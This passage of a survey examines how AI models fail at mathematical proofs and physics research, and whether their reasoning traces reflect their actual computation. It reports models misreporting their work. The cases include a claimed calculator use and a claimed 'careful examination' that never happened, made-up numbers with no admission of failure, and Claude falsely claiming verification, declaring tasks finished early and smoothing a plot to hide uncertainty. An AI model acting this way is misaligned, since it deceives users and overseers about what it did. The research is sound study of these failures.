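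Other attempts at Question 3 replaced its "interpolation" polynomials with simpler, related polynomials that have almost the same name. Williams and two colleagues had already published a solution to that version.

In some attempts at Question 2, the model chose a different W for each member of the family, although the question asks for one W that works for all of them. The solver in the first section who had a separate bound for each interval made the same mistake. Here the mistake turns a hard question into a much easier one with a well-known solution. In some of these attempts, the model stated that it had solved only a weaker problem, and a reader can reasonably use such an answer.

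A proof can also start well and stop before the hard part. In Question 4, Nikhil Srivastava asks whether an inequality holds for a certain way of combining two polynomials whose roots are all real numbers. ChatGPT planned to imitate a known proof of a similar inequality in probability. After a few pages of standard facts and one false claim, it asserted, without giving details, that "the residue calculus", a technique for evaluating integrals, would finish the proof. Srivastava could not make sense of the sequence of steps.

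He also noticed that the plan never uses the fact that the roots are real. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, so no argument that ignores this condition can be right. Weinberger's objection to the proofs for Question 7 is similar. Any reader who checks whether a proof uses each condition the result needs can expose a bad proof without finding the exact line that fails. This check can't show that a proof is good, because a proof may mention every condition and still use one wrongly.

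On Question 6, from Daniel Spielman, Gemini made some correct statements about networks and then explained only vaguely how to complete the proof. Spielman thought the approach was unlikely to work. ChatGPT replied that it could not answer the question and proved a weaker fact instead. That reply conflicts with some press coverage, such as Scientific American, which reported that the systems "could spit out confident proofs" to all ten problems.

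The errors on Question 8 look more like failed reasoning. In this question, Mohammed Abouzaid considers a surface in four-dimensional space made of flat faces, like the surface of a polyhedron, with four faces meeting at every corner. Each face satisfies a geometric condition, the Lagrangian condition. He asks whether we can always smooth the edges and corners while preserving it.

Two solutions contained a correct argument for smoothing the surface near any one corner, essentially the same as the one in the human proof. The next step was to join the smoothed pieces. Both solutions used coordinates that made the calculation simple at each corner and edge, but neither included a proof that neighbouring choices fit together. One relied on the claim that the regions around the edges could be kept apart from those around the corners, even though every edge ends at a corner. The other began by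 smoothing the corners, which changed the surface near the edges, so its method for edges no longer applied.

Abouzaid expected a gap as soon as he saw that the solutions did not discuss compatibility, but in one case he found the exact error only after a careful reading. He adds that long calculations could repair both proofs. The argument for Question 1, by contrast, cannot be repaired because its premise is false.

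### Correct proofs

The models essentially solved the last two questions. Question 9, from Joe Kileel, asks whether a fixed set of polynomial equations can detect a hidden pattern in the scaling of certain four-dimensional arrays of numbers. The best answer found the same equations as Kileel and gave a different proof that they work. Other attempts got the set-up wrong and concluded that no such equations exist.

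In Question 10, Tamara Kolda asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations that arises when a data set has missing entries. The best answer was better than her own because it needed less computation, and she plans to borrow from it.

Both answers had some help from existing work. Kileel had published the three-dimensional version of his question in 2024, and according to Scientific American, a nearly identical proof for Question 9 already existed. Kolda searched for the main idea of the answer to Question 10 and found it in an older paper that the model had not cited. Leaving out the idea's name and source is a fault of scholarship, but it isn't substitution, because the idea fits the problem, unlike the one the model named in its answer to Question 2.

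Companies did better with unreleased systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI judged at least five of the attempts to be probably correct. OpenAI had also been confident about another attempt, which it now considers incorrect. Even people with access to specialists can at first mistake a flawed proof of this kind for a correct one.

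OpenAI said its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes this explanation and objects that the suggestions broke the project's rules. A person who picks out promising strategies is doing part of the checking, so these results are not directly comparable with the single attempts in *First Proof*.

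The ten sets of comments should not be treated as a survey, because the authors mostly described the best attempts and did not report how many attempts contained each fault. Each question also comes from a different field, and the authors had no common standard for what counted as a small gap. Scientific American reports that, for a second batch of questions, the team counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to patch.

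### False citations and skipped steps

Models also invented lemmas in subjects other than that of Question 5. *QED*, the report on a proof-writing system mentioned earlier for its frequent citation errors, describes invented lemmas, wrong attributions and links to nonexistent pages in the output of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. It doesn't give the share of citations that were faulty, so we can't compare it with other studies or tell whether newer models do better.

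The experts also noticed that models often proved routine facts at length, then passed over the hardest step with a phrase like "clearly, X holds". A person who understood the problem would usually do the reverse. If such phrases appear mostly at the hardest steps, saving space is not a convincing explanation for them.

A small experiment suggests that the models could sometimes supply the missing argument. The developers had GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, make five attempts at each of two open problems in probability that the full system had solved. All ten attempts omitted essential steps. The full system requires the model to mark the most difficult original steps and explain them in complete detail. Without that rule, the system worked out the easier half of the proof, a lower bound, but only sketched the harder upper bound. The full system, with the rule and all its other checks, produced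 proofs of 20 and 15 pages that experts accepted.

So a model that only sketches a step may still be able to fill it in. Guo and colleagues found that an instruction to be rigorous hardly helped, but *QED* does much more than give an instruction. Separate copies of the model check each proof, and the system sends failed proofs back for revision, sometimes many times. The developers chose these two problems because the system had succeeded on them, so the experiment doesn't show how often repeated checking and revision works.

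### An audit of unsupported premises

The false premise in Question 1 had no citation to look up. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried to detect such claims automatically. They first drew up four types of failure from the comments in *First Proof*. "Citation fabrication" covers the invented lemmas of Question 5, and "premise smuggling" covers the false premise of Question 1. "Silent problem reformulation" means answering an easier question, as in Question 3. "Local-to-global compatibility gaps" occur when steps work separately but nobody has shown that they fit together, as in Question 8.

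They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and weaker model than those in *First Proof*, write three proofs for Question 1, two for Question 2 and three for Question 5. All eight failed. One of the researchers read them and found at least one smuggled premise in each.

The automatic audit had two stages. First, a program searched for phrases such as "fundamental result", "standard argument", "well-known" and "clearly". Then another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, checked each flagged sentence and the text around it. It looked for substantial claims that the proof depended on but neither proved nor supported with a citation.

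| Proof | Unsupported premise | Telltale phrase | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, first | The phi-four measure is equivalent to the free field measure | Yes | Yes |
| Question 1, second | Certain random quantities are always finite, which glosses over the effect of adding a function | Yes | Yes |
| Question 1, third | Powers of the field expand by the rules of ordinary algebra | No | No |
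| Question 2, first | A known theorem covers an integral that contains an extra factor | No | No |
| Question 2, second | No choice of W and V can remove a certain obstacle | Yes | Yes |
| Question 5, first and third | Results from the classical setting carry over unchanged | No | No |
| Question 5, second | A result follows directly from a definition, and a "standard argument" applies | Yes | Yes |

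The second stage confirmed five sentences as smuggled premises, and the human reader agreed with all five. These sentences came from four of the eight proofs, so the audit missed the other four.

In the first proof for Question 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash states the false equivalence and adds, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." Banerjee and Bhattacharjee at one point attribute this wording to the model tested in *First Proof*, but Hairer's comments describe the same false premise without containing the phrase. In their abstract, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also describe all eight proofs as using phrases of this kind, but their account of the individual proofs shows that only four did.

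The four missed proofs show the limits of searching for phrases. In the first proof for Question 2, the model used a real theorem about an integral. The integral in the question contains an extra factor, called a twist, which the theorem does not cover. The twist is the whole point of the question, and the model had in effect answered without it. The sentence that used the theorem contained none of the listed phrases, so it never reached the second stage.

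A longer list of phrases would not solve this problem, because correct proofs name theorems in the same words. A checker has to compare the theorem's hypotheses with the problem, and the second stage was not designed to do that. It received only a few lines around each sentence and was instructed to clear any claim with a citation, so it would have passed a misused theorem that had a valid reference.

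Banerjee and Bhattacharjee estimate that checking the hypotheses of each named theorem would have caught three of the four missed proofs, and later audits could add this step. The exception is the third proof for Question 1, which treats powers of a random field like powers of ordinary numbers and names no theorem whose hypotheses could be checked.

The audit also checked 22 citations for fabrication. It matched 16 to real papers and left six unresolved, but confirmed none as invented. The matches are weak evidence that the citations were sound, because a shared surname was enough for a match. One number theory reference was matched to a paper on gravitational waves. Still, the wrong answers to Question 1 did not depend on bad references. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee conclude that giving models access to the literature could reduce invented citations but would not stop them from asserting a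 false premise without citing anything. This is reasonable, though a model that looked up the phi-four measure might learn that its premise was false.

Eight proofs are enough to show that smuggled premises occur and that a search for phrases can miss them, but too few to show how often either happens. If the audit catches half of a sample of eight, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Five correct flags out of five are weak evidence too, since a method that was right only 55% of the time would get that result about once in 20 tries. These figures understate the uncertainty, because they treat the proofs as independent when all eight came from one model answering three questions.

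The sample was also easy because every proof in it was wrong, so the audit could not flag a sound proof by mistake. The search found one harmless use of "well-known", attached to an elementary fact, which would have tested whether the second stage could identify fair usage. The software crashed on that sentence because of a formatting error, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee left it out of the results.

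## What reasoning traces and the networks' internal activity show

A model's reasoning trace might show whether the model worked out a step that it calls "standard" in its finished proof. But the trace is also text that the model has learned to produce, so it too could contain familiar phrases in place of reasoning.

Researchers have therefore also altered steps in the traces to see whether the answer changes, and examined the network's internal activity while it writes. Outsiders can seldom do any of this with the strongest models. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, so most of the evidence comes from older models or from smaller ones that anyone can download.

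### Mathematicians reading traces

In 2025, OpenAI gave 29 raw reasoning traces from its model o3-mini-high to the research group Epoch AI. The model had written them while working on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with definite final answers, and had answered correctly in 13 of the 29. Fourteen mathematicians read the traces.

The model's knowledge impressed the raters, who gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant results on about 66% of the traces. It could often find the right theorems even when a problem's author had disguised the technique, which suggests it didn't depend only on obvious cues in the wording.

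The model was less careful in using those results. About 75% of the traces contained hallucinations, often a misremembered term or formula. One mathematician noticed that the model would name a formula and then write "(…)" in place of details it couldn't recall. In another trace, the model made a correct conjecture and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing", and it happened in a substantial minority of the correct solutions. One reader compared the model to a keen graduate student who "can name-drop many results and authors" but hasn't absorbed them.

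The traces did at least show the guesses. But o3-mini-high is now an old model, OpenAI supplied only some of its traces, and Epoch AI didn't investigate whether those traces reflected how the model had reached its answers.

### Whether "wait" marks a better idea

Traces often contain phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate", which read like the moment when a solver spots a mistake. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether these moments help. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. They collected over a million traces at different stages of training and used GPT-4o to mark those in which the model explicitly switched approaches.

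About 6.3% of the traces contained such a change. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of traces with a change led to a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of the others. This comparison is misleading because over 80% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a change. The results for each task are more informative.

| Task | Traces with a change | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without |
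|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In mathematics, the model did much worse when it changed its approach, partly because it did so more often on hard problems. Allowing for differences between problems shrank the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't prove that changing approach does harm, since the model may switch because its attempt is already failing. After the same adjustment, the apparent benefit of changing approach on crosswords could be due to chance.

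Reconsidering helped more when the researchers prompted it. They had the model answer each question again after a line beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", and its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. Some of this gain may come from the second attempt itself, whatever the prompt's wording.

The evidence is thinner for larger models. At every setting, GPT-4o was less accurate after a change of approach, while DeepSeek-R1 produced too few clear changes to support a conclusion. The detector also relied on explicit wording, so it would have missed changes of approach that weren't stated in the text. For now, the word "wait" in a reasoning trace is poor evidence that the model has found an error.

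### Correct answers without an argument

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for skipped arguments in the written working behind correct answers. Their best example is a problem from the 2024 Putnam, which asks for all positive integers *n* such that

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The only such *n* is 1, for which a = 3, b = 2 and c = 3 is a solution.

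Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running without its reasoning mode, found that *n* = 1 works. For *n* = 2, it tried a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which makes the left side 14 and the right side 16. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more, although its working contains no such examination.

A real argument takes only a few lines. Suppose *n* = 2, and consider remainders on division by 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so 2a² leaves 0 or 2, while 4c² leaves 0 or 1. These remainders must match because 2a² and 4c² differ by 3b². Both are therefore 0, so 3 divides a and c. Then 9 divides 3b², so 3 divides b as well. Dividing a, b and c by 3 gives a smaller solution, and we could repeat this forever, which is impossible with positive integers. For *n* of 3 or more, a similar argument works with 2 instead of 3. First b must be even,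 then a, then c, and halving all three gives a smaller solution.

The model wrote "careful examination" in place of this argument. When the researchers showed the same model the step in a new conversation and asked whether the step was obviously invalid, it answered yes, so it could recognise the gap it had failed to acknowledge in its original answer.

To look for more cases, Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models, a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of three developers, 215 Putnam problems with hard-to-guess answers. They kept only the solutions with correct answers. They then used language models to pick out the steps each conclusion depended on and answer eight yes-or-no questions about each step, and reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

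For all three developers, the reasoning model took these shortcuts less often than the ordinary one, by about 17 percentage points. Shortcuts seem to be more likely on some problems than on others. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a usual rate of 18.8%. The samples are small (Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 69 of the 215 problems without its reasoning mode), and the shortcuts include illogical steps other than substitution.

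In a second experiment, the researchers found that models changed their reasons to suit an answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it usually answered no again, and in one response it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in a meaningful sense.

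The researchers tested 4,834 pairs of opposite questions like these. GPT-4o-mini was consistently biased towards one answer on 13.5% of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning trace, on 0.04%. A different wording might lead a model to recall different facts, which could explain some of these cases, but not those in which the model cited the same facts and changed the argument.

### Changing a step

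Reading a trace can reveal a missing argument, but it can't show which steps the model used. To test whether a model used a particular step, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in that step. They cut the trace off after it, made the model answer at once, and measured how much the change affected the probability of the model's original answer. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects.

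Suppose changing a step lowers the probability from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30% to 26% when they are altered. The step's score is (0.02 + 0.04)/2, or 0.03. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH competition problems, about 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. A third model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps.

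Some of the decorative steps were checks. One trace included a correct check of the result, but when the researchers altered the numbers before that step, the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

However, a step that scores low isn't necessarily for show. The model has to answer immediately, so a step that prepares for a later calculation may not affect the answer yet. A check that confirms a result may also score low because it leaves the answer unchanged. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some ways a step matters. The method also works by changing numbers, so it isn't well suited to a step that consists of a theorem's name.

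In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly and inserted an error into its working. They then let the model keep writing and counted how often it reached a wrong answer.

| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Wrong answers after the inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
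| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps constrain the answer more when the task is harder for the model. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 followed the inserted errors less often.

They attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty, but the type of error seems to matter too. On BBH's multistep arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while inserting a false statement did so less than 25% of the time. A good solver should also recover from errors. A model that ignores a wrong number in an easy sum may be correcting it using the original question, so its recovery is weak evidence that it never used its written steps.

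### Traces that help without making sense

Subbarao Kambhampati's group trained models on traces unrelated to the problem (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). The models were small networks that learned only to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, each network wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* explores the square with the lowest total of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. Its rules are exact, so a program can check every line of a trace, which isn't possible for reasoning written in ordinary English.

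Some networks learned from correct traces. Others learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but with each maze's trace swapped for one from a different maze. Networks trained without traces solved 10.0% of new mazes. Those trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, although none of their correct paths came with a valid trace. In another comparison, on a type of maze new to both networks, the one trained on swapped traces solved 95.4% and the one trained on correct traces solved 62.1%.

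Reinforcement learning then widened the gap between how often paths were correct and how often traces were valid. One network trained on correct traces went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

In a 2024 study at New York University, described by Quanta Magazine, strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. Kambhampati compares traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter. The group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), also criticises researchers who treat a long trace as a sign of hard thinking. The maze results support that criticism. The rank correlation between a problem's difficulty and the length of the network's trace was 0.98 on familiar mazes (1 would mean exactly the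 same order) but only 0.02 on unfamiliar ones.

The networks may still have been computing something useful. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens in a trace from their meaning as English. A model produces each token in a separate round of computation, and the tokens can carry the state of a longer process from one round to the next. A trace can therefore be useful to a model without being a faithful report of its reasoning, just as a knot in a handkerchief can remind someone to buy milk even though nobody else could work that out from the knot.

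The maze networks also differ from language models in their training. A network trained entirely on swapped traces can learn to ignore their content. A language model has learned from text in which later steps usually depend on earlier ones, which may be why inserted errors could mislead Gemma. This explanation fits another experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which accuracy fell when they swapped only a small share of the training traces and recovered only as the share grew. Irrelevant traces seem to do the most harm when the training data also includes relevant traces that the network can learn to rely on.

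### Following a calculation inside the network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model" to imitate much of the network using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many match a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

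For each prompt, they drew a graph showing how the active features influenced one another and the output, then removed the parts that made little difference. The graph describes the replacement, an imperfect copy of the original model, so they tested the graph's predictions by suppressing or adding features in the original.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step without writing it down. The graph also contained a more direct path to the answer, so recall and reasoning can contribute to the same response.

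The researchers then compared the model's written working with its graph on two calculations. For the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it took the square root of 64, and the graph included that step. For the cosine of 23,423, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. A real calculation could start by subtracting 3,727 full turns from 23,423 radians, which leaves about 5.57 radians, and the cosine of that is about 0.755. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers think the model was guessing, though they can't rule out a calculation that their method failed to detect.

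In another version, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the prompt added that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, and its graph showed that it had worked backwards by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's working led to those instead. The model still found the correct square root when given the same kind of suggestion.

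The claim about the calculator is a clear substitution, but a false description of a method doesn't always mean the model guessed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the same model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total while another finds its last digit, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not how it had calculated the sum.

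These are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours to analyze, so they couldn't yet apply the method to the thousands of words in a long trace.

### When the answer becomes readable

Looking inside a network takes less work with a probe, a small program that learns to predict something about a model's behaviour from its internal activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) builds a very simple probe by averaging the activity before "yes" answers and the activity before "no" answers, then taking the difference between the two averages as a direction. For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activity points in that direction. The paper takes its measurements at the last token before the model begins its reasoning, so a successful prediction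 would mean that information about the answer was present before the model wrote any working.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used a more complex probe to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B throughout their traces. At each stage, they compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the answer. In one, they cut off the trace and made the model answer immediately. In the other, they showed the trace so far to a second language model and asked whether the trace indicated an answer.

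On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early in the trace, well before the second model could identify an answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the second model improved.

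| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

So DeepSeek-R1's traces kept pace with its internal activity on the hard questions, but GPT-OSS's did so less closely.

One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. Before the trace began, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer based on an older version. Its prediction changed at about the point where the difference between the versions appeared in the trace.

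Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of trace "performative", which may be too strong. A solver can have a likely answer in mind and still use the working to check it, as the physicist in Chi and colleagues' study did when she read on to check her first idea. But stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy, so the extra checking rarely changed the result on these questions.

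They also found that changes of mind were about twice as common in traces where the probe wasn't highly confident throughout. This is consistent with d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's finding that changes of approach go with lower accuracy in mathematics if models reconsider when they are unsure, since they are also more likely to be wrong then. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a model wrote that it was reconsidering and when the probe's prediction shifted.

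Probes that read an answer from a model's internal activity may be detecting whichever candidate the model is about to mention, rather than a decision about the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using correct solutions in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before the right one. One probe predicted the wrong candidate 96.6% of the time from the activity just before the model named it. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activity, was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

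When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with its reasoning mode on, they found the opposite pattern, with the final answer easier to read than the next candidate. The two tests used different models, questions and probes, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Han and colleagues' warning applies mainly to probes used just before a model names a candidate. The problem they describe is less likely to explain the main result in *Reasoning Theater*, where the probe was already accurate at the start of the trace and the forced answers supported it.

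### Why hard problems can still have empty steps

Jia and Mu, using altered steps, and Boppana and colleagues, using probes, both found that the trace matters more when a question is hard for the model. This is encouraging, because readers most need to see the working on hard problems. But Arcuschin and colleagues found empty steps in correct solutions to Putnam problems, which are also hard.

These findings are compatible, because a trace can contain everything that led to an answer without containing a proof. In the example with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ, Claude may have reached its answer as its working suggests, by trying a few numbers and guessing the rest. If so, the only false part of the working was the claim of a "careful examination".

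Whether a trace is faithful matters less for judging a proof than for judging the model that wrote it. A complete and valid derivation proves the result even if the network found the answer some other way, and an accurate account of the network's activity can't make up for a missing derivation. But someone who wants to predict whether the model will check a theorem's hypotheses next time needs to know whether it used the check it wrote down, and a convincing trace can't establish that by itself.

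## Evidence from physics, medicine and automated research

A mathematical proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it, but a calculation in physics may not. Every line of algebra can be correct even though the starting formula describes a different physical system. Physicists also use approximations that hold only over a certain range, and they often don't state that range. No proof assistant can catch a wrong starting formula or an approximation used outside its range. But where a conclusion rests on data, researchers can change the data and see whether the language model's conclusion changes too.

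### Formulas used outside their range

Many approximations in physics come from a Taylor series, which replaces a complicated function with a polynomial that matches it near one point. For example, 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x + x² − x³ near x = 0. At x = 0.1 the polynomial gives 0.909, which is correct to three decimal places. At x = 2 it gives −5, but the true value is 1/3. This series works only for x between −1 and 1, a condition that plays the same role as a theorem's hypotheses.

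*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 57 problems, from undergraduate exercises to steps in research papers. The best models solved almost all of the undergraduate problems but only 15% to 18% of the research-level ones. These scores are out of date because the models tested, such as o1 and o3-mini, were from early 2025.

One problem required a cubic polynomial in b that approximates the area under a certain curve between b and 1. It had to be at least 90% accurate for every b from 0 to 1. The models o1 and o3-mini used a Taylor series around 0, but this function's series diverges everywhere except at 0. Its first few terms are still accurate very close to 0, and the models assumed that b was small. They then used the same formula at b = 1. The cubic from this method gives about 3.1 for the area from 0 to 1, but the correct value is about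 1.65. A series around 1 gives 1.55, which is accurate enough.

This is substitution, because the models used a standard technique without checking whether it applied. Chung and colleagues report that the model seemed to know the formula held only for small b, so missing knowledge probably wasn't the cause. Sometimes o3-mini also asserted that the whole area was π/2, but couldn't prove this despite repeated requests. That value is within 5% of the truth, so a grader who checked only this number, and required only 90% accuracy, would have accepted it.

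In another problem, the model had to calculate a small correction to a particle's magnetism from its interaction with a heavier particle. It reproduced the standard formula from the literature, but the interaction in the problem contained an extra factor of 1/√2. The correction depends on the square of the interaction's strength, so the standard formula gives twice the correct value. The extra factor resembles a method-changing edit, but it arose naturally because physicists define the same quantities in slightly different ways.

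When the intermediate steps became too complicated, models often gave only a final answer, with a phrase such as "after a lengthy (but straightforward) calculation". Chung and colleagues found no evidence that the models had done these calculations, but couldn't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full traces. In one solution, o1 found that two factors multiplied to zero, which would have made the whole expression equal zero. To avoid this, it made up a rule that the factors must be kept separate. It still reached the correct answer, which Chung and colleagues think it guessed or remembered.

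Other errors came from missing knowledge. The model QwQ presented two coefficients from quantum mechanics as coming "from standard tables or textbooks", but gave their sizes as √(2/3) and √(1/3) when both should be 1/√2. It used the right kind of formula for the problem but recalled the coefficients incorrectly.

### Newer physics problems

For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 physicists write 71 unpublished research challenges with hard-to-guess answers. GPT-5 solved 5.7% of them on its own and 12.6% when it could run code and search the web.

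A physicist read the models' responses to one challenge, about detecting errors in a quantum computer. In an easier part, almost all the models identified the right approach, which was to count the possible errors, give each a probability and combine them. The hardest part needed the same approach and a program to track how errors spread from one operation to the next. Models that couldn't run code made up the numbers they needed and justified their answers at length. None of them reported being unable to solve the problem.

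GPT-5 solved the full challenge in four out of five attempts when it could run code and in none when it couldn't, so the main obstacle was the size of the calculation rather than a lack of physics knowledge. The long justifications were substitution, since they replaced a calculation the models hadn't done. The physicist found the weakest models' guesses easy to spot because they changed from one attempt to the next. The best models' mistakes on the easier part were more dangerous because they were hidden in the algebra or assumptions of a plausible answer.

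Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the original CritPt problems with 35.7%, without an agent's tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page. This score doesn't show that it reasons badly about the other 64%. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which Yale physicists re-graded leading physics benchmarks and found that some evaluations were broken and that models were close to the maximum score. A revised set of CritPt problems has since been released.

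The strongest evidence of what current models can do comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which collected 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics. The paper estimates that a typical problem would take a leading specialist up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right when it could use the web and run code, and 92% without the web.

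Many of these problems adapt a published result in a way that changes the answer. One starts from a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and requires the corresponding result in four dimensions. A solver has to change the equations, deal with the points where they break down, and solve them numerically. A model that copied the published answer would fail, as the TPBench models did when they overlooked the factor of 1/√2. Astra's score of 98% is therefore good evidence that it usually adapts familiar methods to the problem.

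Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, because performance dropped only slightly without web access. This is plausible, but the models could also have rederived some of the formulas. Even remembering a formula isn't substitution if the model adapts it correctly. The main limitations are that the graders checked only final answers, and that some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems, so a few solutions may have leaked.

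### A physicist supervising Claude

Problems with a known answer can't show how a model behaves over weeks of research. In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a full calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. It concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The standard approximations break down at one point in this number's distribution, and the project aimed to correct the prediction there. Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions and never edited its files himself.

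Within three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft that looked professional, with plots in which theory and simulation agreed. Over the course of the project, however, Schwartz caught Claude making several claims that were untrue:

- Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage of the project after finishing 7 of the first stage's 14 tasks.
- It presented a plot with a standard band of uncertainty, but had left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, and had then smoothed the curve to make it look better.
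- It wrote documents that claimed to verify its formulas, using coefficients that didn't appear in the paper.
- It asserted that one kind of radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. When it derived the relationship from scratch, it found that the change depends on the square of a component of momentum.

The most serious error was in the formula on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it unmodified from a different physical system. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz took hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude that one part was wrong and that it needed to derive a new function from first principles. Claude did so, corrected the formula and recalculated the later results.

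The copied formula is a clear case of substitution. Claude later derived the right one, which shows that it already had the ability to do so. In the false claims of verification, Claude said it had checked its work when it had not. The altered plot is worse than either, because Claude changed a result to make it look right.

Claude also failed to identify which standard checks to run. When Schwartz named a check, Claude usually completed it in about five minutes, and every check exposed mistakes. He told it never to skip steps with phrases like "this becomes" or "for consistency", but such instructions helped only a little. Having GPT and Gemini check the work helped more, although all three models missed the same terms in a few cases.

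Claude's confessions to Schwartz, such as "I was just masking the problem", are much weaker evidence than his own discovery of the wrong formula. Claude made them when he challenged it, and he also found that under pressure it would give the answer he seemed to want, so the confessions could be answers of that kind. The account also covers only one project, and its publisher, Anthropic, makes Claude.

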